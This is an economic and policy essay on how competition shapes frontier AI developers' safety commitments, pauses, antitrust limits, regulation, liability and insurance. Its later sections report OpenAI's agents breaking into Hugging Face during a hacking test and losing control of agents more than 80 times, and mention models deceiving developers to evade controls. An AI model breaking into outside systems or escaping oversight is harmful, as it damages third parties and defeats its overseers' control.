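In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never came close to giving it the promised 20%.

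OpenAI's 20% pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power the company had in July 2023. If capacity tripled every year, the promised amount would be about 2% of the total after two years (20%/9).

Competition probably played a part. ChatGPT's success had made chips scarce, and using them to serve customers or train the next product brought in money. But the team might have lost influence even without rivals, because of a bitter conflict inside the company. In November 2023 Sutskever had helped to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

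### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's first rules for dangerous models, from December 2023, scored each model's risks after counting its safeguards and allowed release only if the score was "medium" or lower. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped that score and allows the release of a model with a High level of dangerous ability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The new rule may allow much the same models as the old one, even though it sounds weaker, because the old scores also counted safeguards.

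A clearer change is the new clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 61% and still meet the last condition. It might also meet the condition on overall risk, since people who want such help can already get it from the rival. But if every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all, as in Polborn's model.

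Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause when it came out. The Decoder noted that the rewrite followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, which also suggests competitive pressure. Other parts of the rewrite seem to reflect better thinking about risk. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new text more sensibly organised and better on the danger of a model misbehaving inside the company. It still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the text does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

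OpenAI has not announced any use of the clause. In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it said it was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind adopted a similar condition two months before OpenAI, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. That version describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A September 2025 version added new risks, such as models that manipulate people.

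Google's argument is that guarding a model against thieves does little good if they can steal an equally dangerous one from another developer. This concerns the safeguard's effectiveness, so it would apply even if the safeguard didn't reduce sales. A company can therefore believe the argument without being under financial pressure, though it is also convenient for a company that is.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

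Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 went further than the other two. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Of these recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

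From the start, even Anthropic's old policy had an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version turned what had been an exception into the main rule for the most dangerous models.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation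 RAND had judged the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic spoke more directly about competition to the press. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

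A monopolist facing the same ambiguous tests and impossible security standard would also have had to rewrite the rule or stop, but it could have stopped without losing ground to rivals. The unworkable rules explain why Anthropic had to change something, and competition does more to explain why it chose to keep going. The price war with OpenAI did not cause the change, because the new policy came out more than three months before the first reports of price cuts. Anthropic was also still accepting costs for safety, since it refused the Pentagon's terms two days after releasing the policy.

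Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, keeps some promises to delay. They apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

| | Rivals known to be careful | Rivals careless, or nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly ahead | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead has gone | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead has gone |
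| Rivals level or close behind | Match their safeguards, and delay if necessary | No promise to delay |

The last cell describes the competitive situation that worries people most, in which Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. Even a clear lead may not give it enough time. If Anthropic needs nine months to contain a risk, is six months ahead, and considers a two-month lead insignificant, the promise lapses after four months, with five months of work left.

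OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to match its rivals' safeguards until it has strong evidence that they are careful. Better information about rivals could therefore make Anthropic stricter, but it could also release OpenAI from its own rules.

### What the companies did during the price war

The companies' texts fit the idea of adaptation better than their conduct in the second half of 2026 does. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power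 as running the models being monitored. The large run was still on hold on August 21, when OpenAI cut the price of Sol, so a company can cut its prices and spend more on safety at the same time.

OpenAI's framework still left it room to continue. The company had to halt development of any model with Critical abilities, the most dangerous level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7 it decided that its Astra model might be at that level for hacking. Some smaller training continued, and the large run restarted on August 28. Four days later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient, and the model went on sale that week. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began only with the formal finding, by which time the safeguards existed. A company that decides when it has crossed a threshold therefore has some control over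 when its promise applies.

OpenAI was making these changes as it rewrote its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company planned to devote more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a less reassuring report from the same week, describes a Financial Times story that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

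Anthropic also slowed down on its own. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

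Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. If it took six more generations of models to reach dangerous abilities, the waiting periods would add only 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait a small first step, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

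### Promises to stop together

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a joint pause, but Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). In June Anthropic proposed that the leading developers work out a way to pause together, while OpenAI argued for a different approach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to EM360Tech, Anthropic's conditions were that well-funded developers in several countries take part and that everyone know when a pause starts, when it ends and who checks that developers comply.

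In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for a slower pace now. By November 30, OpenAI had moved closer to this position with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

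Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would keep racing even if it knew that all the others had stopped. Only a penalty could sustain a pause in that case. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said in January, they face an easier problem, because each would stop if the others did. Good information might then be enough to sustain a pause. Fudenberg and Koh find that competing firms face this easier problem once the danger is large compared with the profit from continuing.

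OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an older and more drastic promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival that is ahead would remove the reason to race, since the company behind would gain more from helping than from catching up recklessly. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the rival shares its values and is careful enough, and it has a strong incentive to find fault. When it made the promise, OpenAI was a non-profit with little to lose. By 2026, its investors had put in more than $100 billion and expected it to win customers from the company it might have to assist.

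### What each company would have to see and believe

A company that pauses only if its rivals do needs to find out quickly if one of them resumes. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy for weeks, so it is hard to hide from anyone inside the company. Smaller experiments are easier to hide, and so is using a finished model to write code for the next one. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had kept to its 14-day wait.

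Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with much the same access as its staff, could help. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists their use among five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. Of the five, it is the one Anthropic has been readiest to adopt on its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

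METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other had stopped training, without revealing technical secrets. Publication delays would make this less useful. If METR noticed one week into a six-week pause that a company had resumed training, and published its report 30 days later, the other company would find out on day 37, with five days left. For a joint pause to work, METR would need permission to alert the other company immediately.

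Evaluators can check what a company is doing now, but they can't show that it will continue next month. Each company must also believe that its rival would rather match a pause than exploit it. The two companies' recent delays may help a little, because a company that has already given up time for safety is more likely to do so again. Neither can be confident about developers that have no evaluators, and the agreements with METR do not cover Google, Meta or the Chinese companies.

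### When a joint slowdown counts as a cartel

Even companies that trusted each other might break the law by agreeing to slow down. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In September, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" (Fortune, 2026).

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output regardless of their benefits, and judge most other agreements by their effects on competition. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new models for six months, a court could treat that as a limit on output, because customers would wait longer for better and cheaper products. An agreement limited to one dangerous kind of experiment would be easier to defend. OpenAI's promise to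 assist a rival raises the same problem, because a deal in which one leading company stops competing with another resembles a merger or a division of the market.

AI developers that agree to pause together may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by citing safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would have to show that their pause made competition work better, or persuade a court that it restrained something other than trade.

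Governments have also acted against companies that cooperated to hold back safety. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. In both cases the companies were working together on a technical problem, as AI developers would be if they met to agree on safety standards. The developers could likewise choose a low standard that suited them all.

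### Cooperation that is already legal

A company may legally watch its rivals and decide alone to slow down. Anthropic made its conditional promises this way, without its rivals' agreement. Companies may also lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition, so the employees' statement to the US government is legally safe.

Competitors can also share safety research and warnings about misuse, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have done through the Frontier Model Forum since 2023. Under an American law on joint research and standards, courts must weigh the benefits of such projects, and companies that register them are liable only for actual damages rather than triple that amount. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned project, but a favourable answer does not stop a customer from suing.

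In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. Congress could go further and exempt a joint slowdown from antitrust law. One precedent is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used it in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Under a similar arrangement for AI, officials would approve the terms of a pause and attend the companies' meetings.

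*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) considers a scheme in which all developers hire the same auditor. If one model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer and the others would pause related work until they had safeguards. The companies would have less need to talk to each other, but they would still have agreed to stop at the same time, so sharing an auditor does not by itself remove the legal risk.

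### The case against an exemption

The simplest objection is that customers would pay more if new models were delayed. New models have been a main source of lower prices. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, halved the cost of a typical coding job. A six-week delay in that release would have cost a customer that spent $1 million a month on the older model about $700,000. Customers would lose these savings even if the companies never discussed prices.

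OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a slowdown raised their prices by 5% and customers bought the same amount, they would earn another $5.4 billion a year, more than the highest estimate of Anthropic's whole safety tax. The two companies would have a reason to want a slowdown even if it made nobody safer, and regulators would find it hard to tell that motive from a sincere concern for safety. A strict antitrust exemption would expire after a few months, cover only named kinds of training, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers.

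An exemption could also protect the leading companies. A pause stops the second-best developer from overtaking the best, and the leaders may design tests that only they can afford. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai already regard Anthropic's proposals as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

But this objection holds only if every developer has to stop. If DeepSeek or Meta could keep going, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their lead within months by pausing alone, and safety would be their only gain. An exemption is most suspect when it comes with rules that hold back newcomers, but without such rules the leaders have little reason to agree to a long pause.

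## Laws and liability that make every developer pay

A law that requires the same safeguards of every developer avoids the antitrust problem, because developers do not have to agree on anything. It can also stop a careful firm from losing a price war because of its safety costs. In the two-firm example, N loses $10 billion a year and S loses $11 billion, because S pays a safety tax of $1 billion. If a law made N pay for the same safeguards, both would lose $11 billion a year. With $50 billion in cash each, both would last about 4.5 years, while without the law N would last five.

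A weaker law closes only part of the gap. If it required safeguards that cost $600 million a year, N would lose $10.6 billion and still outlast S. S could match N's losses by cutting its safety spending to the legal minimum. The two firms together would then spend $1.2 billion on safety instead of $1 billion, but neither would be as careful as S had been.

Rules can also put small firms at a new disadvantage to large ones. If the paperwork requires a legal team that costs $20 million a year, the team takes up 0.1% of revenue at a developer with sales of $20 billion and 10% at one with sales of $200 million. A required filter that adds 1% to computing costs burdens both about equally.

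### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers must bring older ones into compliance by August 2027.

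The Act describes the duties in only a few lines, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each new model and, in most cases, let independent experts test the model. It must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

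For the companies that signed, most of this was existing practice. What the Act adds is a penalty for abandoning it, which matters because several developers have weakened rules they wrote for themselves. It asks for a bigger change from developers that did little testing before, though some of them may fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in its training. For DeepSeek's V3 this gives

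6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the threshold, yet the model caught up with GPT-4o. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous enough, but the Commission has to make that case itself.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, or just over 1% of what it spent that year.

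A fine of that size may not be enough to make a developer comply. Suppose N takes in $20 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, and saves $1 billion by skipping the required safeguards. The largest possible fine is $600 million, so N would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Losing the European market for a year would cost N another $1.8 billion, at a gross margin of 44%. N would then comply if it thought the chance of receiving both penalties was above about 42%.

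The Act also exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. It may therefore not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The law protects employees who report dangers, and it prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

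New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Must reduce risks, not only describe them | Yes | Only as its own framework promises | Only as its own framework promises |
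| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and New York both considered stricter rules than they adopted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version dropped that ban.

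The remaining laws mainly require disclosure. N could publish a framework that promises very little, follow it fully and keep its $1 billion advantage. S promises more and so risks breaking more commitments, which means the law gives it a reason to promise less. Disclosure still has some value in a price war, because published frameworks and incident reports provide some of the evidence Anthropic wants before it matches its rivals' safeguards.

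A law that makes a company keep its safety promises could also help by slowing its competitors. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a firm convincingly commits itself to caution, its competitors slow down too (UChicago Harris, 2026). SB 53 makes such a commitment only slightly more convincing, because a $1 million penalty is tiny for a company with billions in revenue and the company can replace its promise with a weaker one.

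SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Politicians in Washington have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing them. When the idea came up again that November as part of a defence bill, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the proposal out of the bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though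 an executive order cannot cancel a state law.

Supporters of an override reasonably object to the paperwork that differing state laws can create. If 50 states each had different rules that cost $2 million a year to follow, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance. One national rule would be cheaper, and New York reduced the problem by copying much of California's text. But an override without a national standard would remove the common minimum and restore N's full advantage.

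### Damages as a price for carelessness

Instead of telling developers what to do, a government can make them pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a developer without safeguards has a 5% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year reduce the chance to 1%. If the developer must pay for all of the harm, the safeguards save it

(5% − 1%) × $100 billion = $4 billion a year

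It would therefore buy them even if no law required it and its rivals had none.

But making a developer pay for all the harm can lead it to wait too long to release a useful system, because it would bear all the risk for only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues find that a developer's share of the harm should match its share of the benefit. If a safe system earns the developer $10 billion and is worth another $30 billion to customers, the developer gets a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of any harm.

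Getting this share right does not stop two firms from racing each other. In the earlier example, an unsafe system cost its maker up to $50 billion in liability, yet both firms released early when the first to release could keep 80% of the market. Liability would have to reach about $62 billion for each firm to wait regardless of what the other did. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct rules such as the AI Act may be warranted where liability and other indirect measures fall short.

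The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often consider what others in the industry do. If a price war made every developer cut its testing, each could argue that little testing had become normal. American courts do not have to accept that argument. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

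### When the developer cannot pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. In the example, the safeguards are worth $1 billion a year only if the developer would have to pay at least $25 billion after a disaster, because 4% of $25 billion is $1 billion. A developer with $50 billion in cash would buy them. If it then lost $11 billion a year in a price war, its cash would fall below $25 billion after about 2.3 years, and dropping the safeguards would then save it money. Liability therefore works worst late in a price war, when firms are also under the most pressure to cut costs.

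(In the simplest war of attrition, the risk of losing its future profits would not deter it either, for the reason given earlier.)

Liability doesn't help even a developer with plenty of cash outlast a rival. N pays no damages until a disaster happens, so its runway is still half a year longer than S's. N could win the price war before causing a disaster, or never cause one.

Compulsory insurance would fix both problems, because N would have to pay a premium every year. Suppose the law required $30 billion of cover and insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay out. A careless developer would pay $1.5 billion a year and a careful one $300 million. N would save $1.2 billion in premiums by spending $1 billion on safeguards, so it would buy them.

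Insurers who can offer that much cover are hard to find. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. EconoFact explains that insurers have no reliable data on large AI losses from which to predict the risk. It also cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. If insurers would cover only $5 billion, the careful developer's premium would be just $200 million lower, and N would keep skimping.

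Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. This is better than nothing for victims, but a developer that insures itself pays no premium, so no insurer charges it more for being careless. It may also need that money to survive a price war.

Anthropic has already had to pay part of a much smaller bill, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

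Anthropic has warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could affect it, even if it did not cause the incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Lawsuits would not make a careless rival pay for most of the damage to Anthropic, since courts rarely compensate a company for the public's loss of trust in its industry. A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to want rules that bind its competitors.

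### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California became the second state to sue OpenAI that year. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and it blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also argues that people who use computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments, which is close to an economist's description of a cost that falls on third parties.

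OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to stronger safeguards.

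The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI and its foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

OpenAI took in that much about every five minutes in the third quarter. The penalty could be far larger, because California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. For a million people, it could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant.

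California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI has been losing billions of dollars a quarter, so those profits may be hard to find. The threat of losing profits would be serious in most industries, but it deters a company least when the company is selling at a loss to gain market share.

The court order that California is seeking may matter most. It could require safer test environments and closer monitoring, which would add to OpenAI's already large monitoring costs. A rival with the same weaknesses but no lawsuit would not bear the extra cost. If California wins, though, other developers may take similar precautions to avoid being sued, and the case would start to work like a rule for all of them.

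Florida's June lawsuit relies partly on broader grounds, including negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If a court accepted strict liability for chatbots, developers could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had been as careful as other developers.

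### Public money, public developers and fewer firms

Governments can also reduce the cost of safety. If public research halved the price of S's safeguards, S would lose $10.5 billion a year, so $50 billion would last it 4.8 years. Tsoy finds that subsidies can increase both safety investment and profits, while audits and fines increase safety but reduce profits. If the government subsidizes the company that supplies the model, it could tax that company's business customers to cover part of the cost, since they gain from the extra safety but do not join together to pay for it.

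Safety subsidies are expensive, and they can end up funding faster development. A developer that receives $500 million for safety research it had already planned can spend the $500 million it saves on a larger model. Jensen and colleagues found that a moderate subsidy to one firm can make a race more dangerous. Publishing the subsidised research lets N use it too, which avoids favouring one competitor.

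Choi and colleagues recommend giving academics more computing power and supporting models that anyone can download. SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, that could provide this computing power. Academics might develop different methods, so that a flaw in one system would be less likely to appear in all of them. Cheap alternatives would also make being first less valuable. But free models hold down the prices that fund safety work, and users can remove their safeguards. Choi and colleagues' model cannot capture the effect on safety budgets, because its firms choose only when to release a system, not how much to spend on making it safe.

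A government could also build frontier models itself. According to UChicago Harris, a public project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more cautious. In the earlier example with five developers and large budgets, each spent 41% of its budget on speed, and the chance of disaster was 16.7%. If a sixth, public developer had the same budget but spent only 20% of it on speed, it would reach AGI first about 9% of the time. The chance of disaster would fall to about 15.5%, even if the other developers changed nothing.

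That is a small improvement for a lot of money, given that OpenAI alone spent $34 billion in 2025. The improvement would be larger if private developers slowed down in response, but it would disappear if the public project came under pressure to win, which seems likely if the armed forces fund it.

Reducing the number of developers is cheaper and more controversial. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest. Restricting computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because they would have used part of it for safety. In Polborn's earlier model, however, having only two developers can be the most dangerous case, which is a reason against consolidation. Until researchers know which model is closer to the truth, safety is a weak argument for approving a merger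 that would also raise prices.

### Objections to common rules

The objection that rules protect large companies is partly right, as the compliance costs above show. UChicago Harris offers a more charitable explanation of why AI companies ask for regulation: common rules relieve them of the pressure to cut corners. A company can want both this relief and protection from smaller rivals. California's $500 million revenue threshold spares small developers but creates a sudden increase in costs for those that cross it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million in sales adds $2 million in revenue and $10 million in costs. Phasing in the duties between, say, $300 million and $700 million would make the increase more gradual.

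Strict rules can also push developers out of the market. In Tsoy's model, the supplier leaves if the minimum standard is high enough. During a price war, a less strict rule is enough to have this effect. A developer with a margin of $1 billion a year can absorb a rule that costs it $600 million a year, but if price cuts have reduced its margin to $500 million, the same rule makes it unprofitable.

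Developers may also move abroad to avoid these laws, but this does not help much with the EU's rules, which depend on where a company offers its model. A developer can instead stay out of the EU market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model there and blamed unpredictable regulation. It then loses European sales but can sell everywhere else without the safeguards.

Governments also compete with one another. Choi and colleagues note that the Trump administration promises in its AI plan to remove "red tape" and that the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The delay covers high-risk uses such as hiring software, not the duties on general-purpose models. Choi and colleagues think avoiding a global race may require the United States and China to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

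Finally, a law may require the wrong thing. A rule written for today's models can oblige developers to spend money on tests that no longer reveal much, leaving those with a fixed safety budget less for useful work. China's chatbot tests, for example, may reveal little about the most serious risks. Choi and colleagues cite research by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles on a related problem. Regulators cannot see how dangerous developers believe their models to be, so a simple tax on risk fails. The three propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

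In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard has no effect unless it exceeds what businesses already do, in which case it raises total safety investment. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule could even reduce safety, which Tsoy attributes partly to that model's simpler treatment of costs and competition. Neither result settles what to do about catastrophes, which Tsoy's model leaves out.

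### Which measures help a careful firm most

The table applies the main measures to the two-firm example, with $50 billion in cash for each firm.

| Measure | What it changes | N's runway, years | S's runway, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard at S's level, fully enforced | N's costs | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Compulsory insurance, $30 billion of cover | Both firms' costs | 4.4 | 4.4 |
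| Public money for half the safety tax | S's costs | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Disclosure that wins S $500 million a year in sales, after serving costs | S's revenue | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Compulsory insurance, $5 billion of cover | Both firms' costs | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Damages without insurance | Costs, but only after a disaster | 5.0 | 4.5 |

An enforced standard ranks first, because insurers are unlikely to offer $30 billion of cover. Of the three laws, the EU's Act comes closest to such a standard, although so far its standard depends heavily on what developers write in their own frameworks. Public money ranks second, since it helps S without relying on customers. Disclosure ranks lower than its row suggests, because there is no good evidence that buyers would reward S with $500 million.

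A direct grant or loan would give S more time before it runs out of money, without changing its costs. S needs an extra $5 billion to last as long as N, but N's investors could respond by adding money of their own.

Public developers and mergers mainly change how much profit the survivor earns. If a public developer stayed in the market and cut the survivor's yearly profit before any safety tax from $20 billion to $10 billion, N would wait at most 6.9 years, down from 11, for a rival that was sure to leave. S would wait at most 6.0 years, down from 10. The price war would probably be shorter, but S would still give up first. Mergers among the other developers would raise the survivor's profit, which would give both firms a reason to continue the price war for longer.
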